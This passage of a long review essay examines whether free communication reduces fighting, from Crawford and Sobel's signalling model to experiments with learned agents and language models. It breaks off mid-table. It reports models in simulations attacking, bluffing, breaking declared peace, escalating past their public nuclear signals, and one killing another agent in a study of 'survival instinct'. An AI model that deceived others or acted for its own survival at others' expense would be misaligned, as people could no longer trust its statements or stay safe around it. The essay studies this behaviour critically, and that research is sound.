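The four views first disagree about why cheap talk fails. Sceptics blame selfishness, citing selfish agents that bluffed, babbled or ignored each other. Another explanation is that the agents' interests were too far apart in those games, and that equally selfish agents would have talked usefully if their interests had been closer. If so, cheap talk could prevent some fights between selfish agents but not others.

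Economists have a standard model for telling these explanations apart. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender and a receiver who are both entirely selfish, and asked how much the sender can convey as their preferences diverge.

### A sender that wants the guess too high

In the simplest version, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver then guesses the number. The receiver loses the square of its error, so its best guess is the average of the numbers it still thinks possible. The sender wants the guess to exceed the true number by a fixed bias, b, and loses the square of the distance from that target. Both know b. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the sender to an adviser who agrees with a central bank about when to cut interest rates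 but always wants a slightly bigger cut.

When b = 0.1, complete honesty is not stable, because a sender that knew the number was 0.5 would say 0.6 if the receiver believed it. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.1, the sender would say 0.7.

A vaguer message does better. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the number is below some cut-off t. The receiver then guesses t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". A sender whose number is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, so its target, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

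t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the guesses are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that knows the number is 0.2 would like a guess of 0.3. It says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The sender would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would raise the guess too far.

This lowers the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on cheap talk, that with losses of this kind both sides always prefer the more informative equilibrium.

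As the bias b grows, "low" covers fewer numbers. The cut-off is 0.1 at b = 0.2 and reaches 0 at b = 0.25. When b is larger, even a sender that knows the number is 0 wants a guess above 0.25, which is closer to 0.5 (the receiver's guess without any information) than to 0. Every sender would therefore say "high", and the receiver would learn nothing from the message.

A larger vocabulary does not help, because the bias b limits how many informative messages an equilibrium can have. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so an equilibrium with n informative messages requires b to be less than 1/(2n(n − 1)). This limit is 0.25 for two messages and about 0.083 for three. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven messages.

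In the model, then, communication fails because the agents' interests are too far apart, not because the agents are selfish. But babbling, in which messages carry no information, is an equilibrium at every level of bias, so the theory shows when selfish agents could communicate but not whether they would learn to.

### Selfish learners in the same game

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had pairs of simple reinforcement learners play this game. The number was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender chose from six messages that initially had no meaning, and the receiver chose from eleven guesses.

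Each learner kept a table of the reward it expected from each option. The sender's table had an entry for each pair of number and message, and the receiver's had one for each pair of message and guess. A learner mostly chose the option with the highest entry but sometimes experimented, less often as training went on. After each round, it moved the entry for its choice a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, and the learners' behaviour typically stabilised in less than a million rounds.

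The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts, but they still conveyed a substantial amount whenever an informative equilibrium existed. In this version, informative equilibria exist up to a bias of 0.3, instead of 0.25 as in the original model, because there are only six numbers. If "low" means exactly 0, the receiver guesses 0 after "low" and 0.6 after "high". When the number is 0, the sender prefers the lower guess as long as the bias is below 0.3. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best.

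The learners did less well when their interests were closest. Complete honesty is stable in this version below a bias of 0.1, because the numbers are 0.2 apart and even the smallest possible lie is too large to benefit the liar. But the learners were completely honest only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they were using the code that is best just above 0.1. More experimentation during training brought them closer to the best equilibrium, so part of the shortfall came from the learning process rather than from conflicting interests.

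This is good evidence that selfishness alone does not make cheap talk useless. Each learner adjusted only to its own reward, and the sender got no extra reward for being informative, unlike the agents that Jaques and colleagues trained in Cleanup and Harvest. But the learners were tiny, with 36 table entries for the sender and 66 for the receiver. It is much harder for large neural networks in a complicated world to learn any code.

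In one variation, where low numbers were more common than high ones, the receiver could rely too much on the messages and end up worse off than if it had ignored them all, while the sender ended up better off. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this odd result.

### From shared to opposed interests

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, trained neural networks on a version of the game played on a circle. The sender and the receiver each have a target on the circle, and the bias is the angle between them. The sender knows where the targets are, while the receiver sees only the message and then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target.

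On the circle, the bias can range from 0 degrees, where the targets coincide and interests are shared, to 180 degrees, where the targets are opposite each other and interests are opposed. At 180 degrees, each degree closer to one target is a degree further from the other, so the two losses always add up to 180 and the game is constant-sum.

Full honesty should help both sides only if the bias, the angle between the sender's target and the receiver's, is below 90 degrees. A receiver that learns nothing misses each target by 90 degrees on average, while one that learns everything goes straight to its own target and misses the sender's by the full bias. In the experiments, the agents communicated less as their interests diverged, but communication still emerged when those interests were only partly opposed.

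Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender changes the receiver's behaviour and only the sender benefits. Measures of listening such as those of Lowe and colleagues cannot separate the two, because they record whether a message changed the receiver's behaviour but not who gained. In a fight, a message that makes a rival retreat may be a useful warning or a successful bluff.

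In the fruit-dividing game of Cao and colleagues, selfish agents learned nothing useful from free symbols. Noukhovitch and colleagues reply that communication emerges in that game only if both agents benefit from it. After they changed the game slightly, competing agents did learn to communicate. The agents were as selfish as before, so the original failure had more to do with the payoffs than with selfishness. The result also gives the sceptics some support, since a small change in the rules determined whether the channel was useful.

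Few other experiments involve agents with directly opposed interests. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of research on agents that develop their own codes, found only one study in which agents competed for rewards without any common goal.

### Language models as senders

Language models already have a language, so they do not need to discover a code. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game and put the number, the bias and the payoffs in the prompt. The table compares how informative their messages were with the maximum possible in any equilibrium. A score of 1 means the message reveals the number to within a twentieth of the range, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages leave out one model that often failed to answer in the required format.

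| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the number plus the bias. A receiver that notices this can subtract the bias and recover the true number. In a population that learned from its rewards, senders would respond by exaggerating more, but these models played each round separately and received no feedback on their payoffs. Replacing instructions that stressed honesty with instructions to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

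The models could have sent vaguer messages. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in at least 84 per cent of its messages. The other three reasoning models did so in 20 to 80 per cent of theirs, depending on the model and the bias, and models without reasoning training almost never did.

Being honest did not hurt the senders in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration, and a vaguer sender would have lost more. The result therefore shows that language models can be far more open than the theory predicts for rational players, but it does not show that they stay open when lying would benefit them.

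### Meeting the same partner again

Condorelli and Furlan's learners chose without remembering earlier rounds, so a receiver could not respond to a sender's past lies. Memory greatly changes how much shared interest useful talk requires.

Suppose the receiver finds out the true number after every round. It believes the sender until it catches a lie, and ignores it from then on. With b = 0.1, a lie can raise the sender's payoff by at most 0.01, and only once. Being ignored lowers its payoff by 0.083 in every later round. Complete honesty is the better policy if each round has at least an 11 per cent chance of leading to another. With b = 0.4, no message could be informative if there were only one round, but a 66 per cent chance of another round is enough to make the sender completely honest.

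Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, reached a similar conclusion about animals. Earlier models had shown that cheap talk can survive some conflict if both animals badly need to coordinate. In Silk and colleagues' model, it can evolve without that need, as long as the same individuals keep meeting. They also report that female rhesus macaques use honest calls of this kind to ease interactions in which their interests conflict.

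Repeated interaction helps a receiver only if it can recognise the sender, eventually learn whether the message was true, and survive being lied to.

Staying among the same neighbours can have a related effect even if players remember nothing. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 players on networks where most had about four neighbours. Each player could send a non-binding cooperative signal or stay silent, and then chose whether to give up some of its own payoff to give its neighbour a larger benefit. The simulation deducted a small amount from the payoffs of strategies that involved deception or depended on the other player's signal, to account for the extra reasoning they required.

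Players tended to copy neighbours that were doing better. Occasionally a player adopted a random strategy instead, and this is the only noise in the model, since signals always arrived correctly. On grids, small-world networks and random networks, cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random. Near that rate, the population went round in a cycle:

1. Players that signal, and help only those that signal too, spread among silent defectors. They help one another and give the defectors nothing.
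2. Once defectors are rare, players that signal and help everyone take over, because they save the cost of reasoning.
3. Silent players that help each other but refuse to help signallers then exploit them.
4. Silent defectors exploit those players in turn, and the cycle starts again.

The population stayed stuck in defection for long periods when there were too few random changes, but groups of cooperators broke up before they could grow when there were too many.

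Cheap talk did not achieve this alone. When any player could meet any other, cooperation collapsed without random changes and barely recovered with them. On networks with a few very well-connected players, cooperation was already high, and random changes reduced it. The effect also disappeared when helping or reasoning greatly reduced a player's payoff. Song and colleagues varied the network and the rate of random changes but did not remove the signals, so the simulations do not measure how much talk added to the effect of having fixed neighbours.

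### Where a fight over a resource falls

In Hawk-Dove, the penalty C for losing a fight determines how much the two agents' interests overlap. If C were 0, two Hawks would get 50 each on average, and the total payoff would be 100 whatever the agents did, making the game constant-sum. The higher C is, the more a fight reduces their combined payoff. When the resource is worth V = 100 and C is 200, the agents share a strong interest in avoiding a fight, but they are still completely opposed over who gets it.

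That second disagreement makes claims about strength hard to believe. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender with a low number wants a fairly low guess, but a weak fighter usually wants its rival to think it is as strong as possible. Similarly, every job applicant claims to be a good worker. Wolitzky gives the example of a sender that wants the same response whatever it knows, in which case no message can be informative. Fearon's bargaining problem has this form too, because B wants the lower demand whatever fighting would cost it, even if both sides have a large shared interest in peace.

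The danger of fighting can give weak agents a reason to admit weakness. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) models two animals that know their own strength but not their opponent's, and that display at the same moment. Each then attacks, flees, or pauses before attacking, and a pause gives the opponent time to escape. The stronger animal always wins a fight. Cost-free signals of fighting ability can be stable in this model, as in Enquist's. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) makes the point more generally by constructing honest, cost-free equilibria for two standard signalling games in which interests conflict.

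Agents can also communicate usefully by talking about a question on which their interests conflict less. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The buyer has little reason to believe "buy something", because the seller gains from any sale. But the seller gains equally from either good, so the buyer can believe "this one is better". That message raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and benefits both sides.

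Two foragers could do something similar with two food tiles. Suppose each values one tile at 60 and the other at 40, and neither knows which the other prefers. Each names a favourite. If they name different tiles, each takes the one it named, and if they name the same tile, a fair draw decides who gets which. A forager earns 55 on average if it names its true favourite and 45 if it lies, provided that it would lose too much in a fight for either to contest the result. The scheme needs two tiles because, with only one, the foragers would have no preference between tiles to report.

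No learned agent in these studies could attack. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver picks a number, Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents pick a point on a circle or divide items, and Song and colleagues' players can refuse to help a neighbour but cannot injure it. Hurd's animals can attack, but they are in a mathematical model and do not learn. A direct test would vary how much damage fights do and, at each level of damage, compare agents with and without free messages. The comparison is needed because more damaging fights should become rarer even among agents that cannot talk.

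## Whether agents that already have language fight less when they can talk

Many of the trained agents in earlier experiments could not lie to each other because they had no shared language. Language models start with one, but the motive to bluff remains, and a model can write "I will not attack" just before it attacks.

Learned signalling may fail to stop agents fighting mainly because they lack a shared code, or mainly because opponents have reasons to deceive each other. Language models help to separate these explanations because they already share a language. Letting them talk should reduce fighting if the main problem is the lack of a code, but should make much less difference if it is the incentive to deceive.

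The models in the experiments below also differ from trained agents in that nobody trained them on the game's rewards. They follow written instructions and habits from their earlier training, so a bluff that works in one game does not become more common in the next. The results show how language models behave when they first face a conflict, and the models might behave differently after learning from thousands of conflicts.

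### An attack-or-wait game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave two copies of the same language model a simple choice. In each period, both decide at the same moment whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The instructions rank the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst:

1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
2. Neither attacks.
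3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

In a single period this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents have a reason to hold back only because the game repeats and an attacker gives up any peaceful periods that would have followed. The program stopped after ten periods, but the agents did not know how many there would be.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each played 20 games per condition, for a total of 80 in each. In the silent condition, neither agent could see anything the other wrote. In the communication condition, both could add a cheap-talk message to a public log in every period.

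War, meaning an attack by at least one agent, broke out in 65 per cent of silent games and 42.5 per cent of games with messages. The table gives the counts for each model, derived from the rates Chupilkin reports with one model left out at a time.

| Model | Wars in 20 silent games | Wars in 20 games with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
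| All four | 52 | 34 |

Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for 17 of the 18 wars that disappeared when agents could talk. Sonnet had fought no wars when it couldn't talk. GPT-5 attacked almost as often with communication as without it, and it argued for attacking in nearly half of its public messages.

Wars in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. Chupilkin concludes that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But most of this shift follows from each agent attacking less often. For example, if two agents decide independently and each one's chance of attacking falls from 80 to 40 per cent, two-sided attacks drop from 64 to 16 per cent of games, while one-sided attacks rise from 32 to 48 per cent.

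The same calculation can be applied to the real games by assuming that both copies of a model attack independently, at whatever rate produces that model's number of wars. Without messages, this predicts about 26 two-sided and 26 one-sided wars, almost exactly what happened. With messages, it predicts about 12 two-sided and 22 one-sided wars. There were actually 7 and 27, close enough to the prediction that the difference could be chance. Overall, 79 of 160 agents attacked in the silent games and 41 of 160 in the games with messages.

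The fall in two-sided attacks still matters, because a two-sided attack is the only outcome in this game that is certainly worse than peace for the two agents combined. Both agents rank it below peace. A one-sided attack gives the attacker its best outcome and the victim its worst. Since the outcomes are ranked but have no numerical values, the agents' total may or may not be lower than under peace.

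### Peace before the first message

Chupilkin attributes the fall in wars to the agents' messages to each other. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly pledged restraint and asked for the same in return. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one turn in advance.

The timing does not fit this explanation. A message appeared in the public log only from the period after it was sent, and nearly all wars began in the first period (51 of the 52 without messages and 33 of the 34 with them). The agents had therefore read no messages when they made the choices that account for almost the whole difference.

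Once the agents could read messages, the messages could prevent little fighting, because games that were peaceful in the first period almost always stayed peaceful. This was true of 28 of the 29 such games without messages and 46 of the 47 with them.

The difference in the first period must therefore come from the instructions, or from what the agents expected to happen later. The act of writing a message doesn't explain it, because the silent agents also filled in a message field that nobody else saw. An agent in the communication condition knew that the other would read its message. If it expected talk to keep later periods peaceful, it had more to lose by attacking at once. In that case the channel did reduce fighting, though not through the content of the messages. But the mention of public messages may also have made the models treat the game as an exercise in cooperation.

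Two conditions that Chupilkin did not run would help to tell these apart. In one, the instructions would mention a public log that the agents could read only after the game. If wars fell just as much, the wording would be the likely cause. In the other, the agents would exchange messages before their first choice, so that what they said could have an effect.

He also did not add messages to the two versions of the game in which war was most common. War broke out in all 80 games when the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, and in 65 of 80 games with three agents. The three-agent version would have been a good test of whether two agents use messages to agree to attack the third.

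### Whether the words matter

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent sent one sentence, and the agents read each other's messages before choosing. One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same structure as Hawk-Dove.

The study mainly measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents did so 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages also raised each agent's rate of cooperation by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and the share of rounds in which both cooperated by 26 to 30 points. These ranges imply that rounds in which neither cooperated became less common in every game, by between 7 and 21 points. In Snowdrift, such a round is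 equivalent to two Hawks meeting.

Without messages, however, two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched actions almost every round, even in a game where cooperating was always better. In Snowdrift, 583 of 600 silent pairs of Qwen agents alternated perfectly, and most of these pairs switched in step, so they clashed every second round. Messages reduced clashes by breaking this pattern, but that is little evidence about whether talk can settle a dispute between agents that are each trying to win.

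Lorè and colleagues then tested the words separately by replaying recorded games, changing only the latest message and calculating how likely the agent was to switch. The table gives the reduction in switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the agent switched more.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
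| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Every model was steadier after a real message than after nonsense with the same label, so the words did matter. Compared with silence, though, real messages helped only Qwen and Falcon, and irrelevant text helped Falcon just as much. Extra text can evidently change a model's behavior without giving it any information about its opponent. This makes it more plausible that instructions alone prevented fighting in Chupilkin's first period, although his models were much larger.

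The replay also doesn't measure effects that build up over a game. Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points over whole games, so most of that effect must have come from earlier messages, from the agent's own writing, or from how these changed play.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether models would act on messages made only of numbers. Two agents each sent ten numbers of up to three digits, with no agreed meaning, and then chose an action. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In single-round games, an agent's choice was related to the numbers it had received in 21 of 60 tests. When a program supplied random numbers instead, the agent's choice was related to them in none of 53 tests, although chance alone would produce about three such results.

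Asking the models to communicate made no difference. When the instructions asked only for random numbers, the agents' choices were still related to those numbers in 23 of 57 tests. This relationship does not prove that the agents took each other's numbers into account when choosing. The second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own, so it may have echoed them, and the first agent may then have simply followed the plan behind its own numbers.

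The agents mostly copied numbers from the list of payoffs, and these numbers poorly predicted what the agents would do. In a coordination game called Stag Hunt, the most common exchange between two GPT-4o agents occurred 18 times, after which the agent with cooperative instructions cooperated nine times and defected nine times.

Buscemi and colleagues also let the agents write to each other in English, with widely varying results. They instructed each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In single-round Snowdrift, two selfish Mistral agents almost never yielded, whether or not they could talk. Both got 0, although either could have got 1 by yielding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, English messages raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents from 0 to 14 per cent. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 33 per cent of the time when they could write in English, compared with 74 per cent across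 all other conditions combined.

These agents shared a language and used it fluently, so the lack of one cannot explain why talking failed to help them. A GPT-4o agent with selfish instructions truthfully told its partner that it would protect itself at the partner's expense, and its honesty did not help them cooperate.

### Clashes that neither side wants

Talk has its largest effect where agents would otherwise get in each other's way by mistake. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a shared pool. Each agent needed a particular mix for its own projects and could not see the other's projects. They ordered at the same time, and if their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing that round.

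When a pair orders too much, the result is rather like two Hawks meeting, because each agent tries to take what it wants and neither gets it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. When talk was allowed, each agent could send up to five messages before ordering. The table shows the pairs' reward as a share of the maximum joint reward, and the share of rounds in which they ordered too much and got nothing.

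| Conflict between the agents' goals | Joint reward, silent | Joint reward, with talk | Rounds lost, silent | Rounds lost, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| Medium | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

In the fruit-dividing game of Cao and colleagues, selfish networks had to invent a code, and free symbols did not raise their joint reward. Yao and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could explain what they needed. The two games have different rules, so language may not account for the whole difference, but this comparison is the best evidence that some failures of learned signalling do not carry over to agents that already have a language.

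It is weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody gains when the orders exceed the supply, whereas an attacker often gains from an attack. The silent agents also knew nothing about each other's projects, so they could do little to avoid a clash except order less than they wanted.

Even when they could talk, pairs lost almost a third of the rounds when their goals conflicted most. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information, so the hard part was agreeing on a plan and carrying it out. Some agents stuck to an early proposal or settled for an equal split that earned less. Others lost track of what they had agreed.

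Conversation also takes resources, which most of these experiments leave out. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) deducted energy from five small language models for every piece of text they produced. The agents earned energy by answering questions, and an agent that ran out stopped until another agent donated some. Each day began with a discussion in which every agent recommended an action to all the others.

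The agents survived longer without discussion. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the two largest models lasted an average of 14.0 and 5.2 of the 30 rounds with discussion, and 27.2 and 15.6 without it.

Without discussion, the agents also chose the same question more often, which meant splitting the reward if more than one answered correctly. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run, and Hansen and colleagues credit discussion with preventing them. But more agents also stayed active without discussion, so there were more of them to collide. When Hansen and colleagues kept the discussion but stopped charging larger models more for each piece of text, all five agents survived and there were 19.2 collisions per run. Discussion may therefore have prevented fewer collisions than the first comparison suggests.

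In one version, agents could spend a little energy to sabotage a question, making it worthless to everyone. They did this only four times in all the runs. Hansen and colleagues did not test the sabotage option without discussion, so talking may not be why the agents rarely used it.

### Twenty agents that announce their attacks

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) counted attacks with and without a communication channel in a larger world. Twenty copies of GPT-5 Mini each controlled industry and military forces and could attack about five neighbours. Industry and excess military forces used up a shared natural stock, and everyone lost if it ran out.

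Attacks destroyed forces on both sides. If an agent with eight military units attacked one with five, each lost five, and the attacker could then seize up to three units of industry. An agent with no industry left was out of the game. When agents had a communication channel, they could tell their neighbours each turn whom they would attack next, if anyone. They could not use these declarations to offer terms, such as giving up some industry in exchange for not being attacked.

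| Outcome | Without declarations | With declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |
| Runs in which the shared stock ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Agents surviving | 65% | 35% |

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that declarations reorganise conflict instead of reducing it. In their account, attacks become more concentrated, and as a result many agents die while a core group survives with more of the natural stock. This is what we would expect if communication channels help some agents fight others.

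However, the figures do not establish this. A run ended early if the stock ran out, so the silent runs probably had fewer turns in which to attack. The number of attacks per turn could have stayed the same or even fallen. Bhandary and colleagues also do not report how the attacks were distributed among victims, so readers cannot tell whether the agents were ganging up.

The survival figures have a similar problem. In the silent condition, 65 per cent of agents survived, although the stock lasted in only 60 per cent of runs. The count must therefore include some agents that were still in the game when everyone lost. Longer runs also gave the remaining agents more time to eliminate one another.

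The agents' declarations did not match their next actions 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie, and 65 per cent of the time with it. Most of the agents whose actions did not match had threatened an attack they did not carry out or attacked someone other than their named target. A mismatch was not necessarily a lie, because an agent could have changed its mind between the two turns, as Cicero sometimes did.

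Agents declared peace and then attacked in 0.4 to 2 per cent of all declarations, a total that includes threats. If they rarely declared peace, they could have broken a much larger share of their peace declarations.

Letting some agents see how truthful their neighbours had been made broken promises of peace rarer and kept the shared stock from ever running out, but it hardly changed the number of attacks. Attacks were more common when agents were allowed to lie, at about 345 per run compared with 312 to 321 when they were not.

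Reliable information about strength did not reduce fighting either. In an earlier set of runs, agents that could see their neighbours' industry and forces made nearly three times as many attacks as agents that could not. The runs with this information lasted longer, which explains some of the increase. But an agent that can see who is weak can also choose its targets better, as the stronger agents in Neural MMO could.

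### When there is little to agree on

Language does not help much if the agents have no deal to discuss. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The models could move, send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. Their instructions gave them no goal, not even to survive.

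In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of its trials.

Telling each model, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half its trials. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression under the original wording may reflect a genuine survival instinct.

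They do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five with the original wording and in one with the added sentence. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, attack rates can depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the situation, so Chupilkin's change of instructions could plausibly have had an effect too.

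Masumori and Ikegami report no trials without messages, so the results cannot show whether talking made attacks more or less common. Some agents sent messages announcing what they were about to do. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

The agents seem to have had nothing else to negotiate. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit of energy per step, so two peaceful agents live for about 20 steps each, or 40 in total. If one kills the other at the start and takes its 20 units, the survivor lives for about 40 steps. Killing transfers lifetime from one agent to the other without reducing the total, so the attack is not a costly conflict and there is no bargaining range.

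The agents could not be sure of this, because they saw only the nearby squares. As far as they knew, there might have been food further away, and many pairs searched together until both died. An agent that believed food was close would have had a reason not to fight, though the experimenters knew that belief was false.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents regularly broadcast their plans and shared energy with each other, yet they were more aggressive when food was plentiful than in the other conditions.

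In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

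Signals matched actions about 70 per cent of the time overall, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72 to 75 per cent and Gemini at 50. Claude's average hides a change that would have misled a rival who trusted its early record. Its signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had signalled.

A reputation for restraint can also mislead. GPT-5.2 had often signalled stronger action than it took, and in one game with a deadline, it signalled nuclear escalation and then held back. On the next turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into full nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because of the earlier empty threats. GPT-5.2's signal on that last turn was accurate, but both sides chose their signals and actions in the same step,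 so Gemini apparently could not have used it in time.

None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action they did choose, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. Payne found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and that conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible.

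All 21 games included signals, so the tournament does not show whether the models would have escalated less without them. Still, it shows that models can fail to make peace even when they share a language and have a fairly good record of honesty. The scoring may be partly responsible, because every game produced a winner, usually by a knockout, and a model that expected to lose had little to gain from making a concession.

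## What fights without communication show about agents that can negotiate

Most combat among learned agents still takes place in environments where opponents cannot communicate. Some people take these fights as a sign of what self-interested agents will do to each other whenever resources run short. Others reply that the agents attacked because their designers gave them no alternative, so the fights reveal little about agents that could negotiate a settlement. Looking at what the agents could have done instead of fighting, and whether they would have gained by it, helps in judging between these views.

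### What opponents can do in common combat worlds

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a grid world that can hold up to a million agents, each of which can move, turn or attack. In its gathering game, agents compete for limited food. Trained agents rush to eat at first, but when two come close, they try to kill each other. The basic actions do not include sending a message, but researchers can add new actions, and Zheng and colleagues list communication languages among the things researchers could study with MAgent.

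In MAgent's battle game, two armies try to eliminate each other. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the default rewards as 5 for killing an enemy, 0.2 for hitting one, and −0.1 for being attacked or killed. Suppose an army of 64 kills 30 enemies before the last of its own agents dies. Leaving aside the small amounts for hits and moves, it gains 150 for the kills and loses 6.4 for its own deaths. Neither army would have gained anything by staying apart, so even the losing side does better by fighting, and a communication channel could not help them find a better settlement. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that in jungle, another MAgent game, agents earn more by attacking each other than by eating food.

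Another game called Gathering, unrelated to MAgent, gives agents more reason to settle. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) describes two players collecting apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a fixed time. A player can move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for a while. A player earns nothing for a hit, so its only reason to hit a rival is to have the apples to itself.

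Leibo and colleagues trained the players for 40 million steps under different conditions and found that the players fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, a bigger penalty for losing makes fights rarer. The games differ because a longer removal in Gathering penalizes the rival but also benefits the attacker.

Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive and peaceful players in every combination. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma in which playing aggressively meant defecting.

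A truce would therefore have helped the players, but they may have needed more than a way to talk. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that no amount of communication solves a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant. A commitment from one player to cooperate if and only if the other does would help. A game of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps and players return after being hit, so they might also keep a truce by threatening to retaliate.

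Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the programs that control its players, but the players still have no action for sending a message.

Melting Pot is a larger collection, with more than 80 test scenarios for two to sixteen players. Some of its games are purely competitive, but others, such as a version of Chicken, give players a lot to bargain over. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that communication is the largest area of existing research they left out, and they see no reason others could not add it.

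The table compares these worlds with Neural MMO.

| World | Messages between opponents | Trade | Surrender | Binding deals | Could opponents gain by settling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
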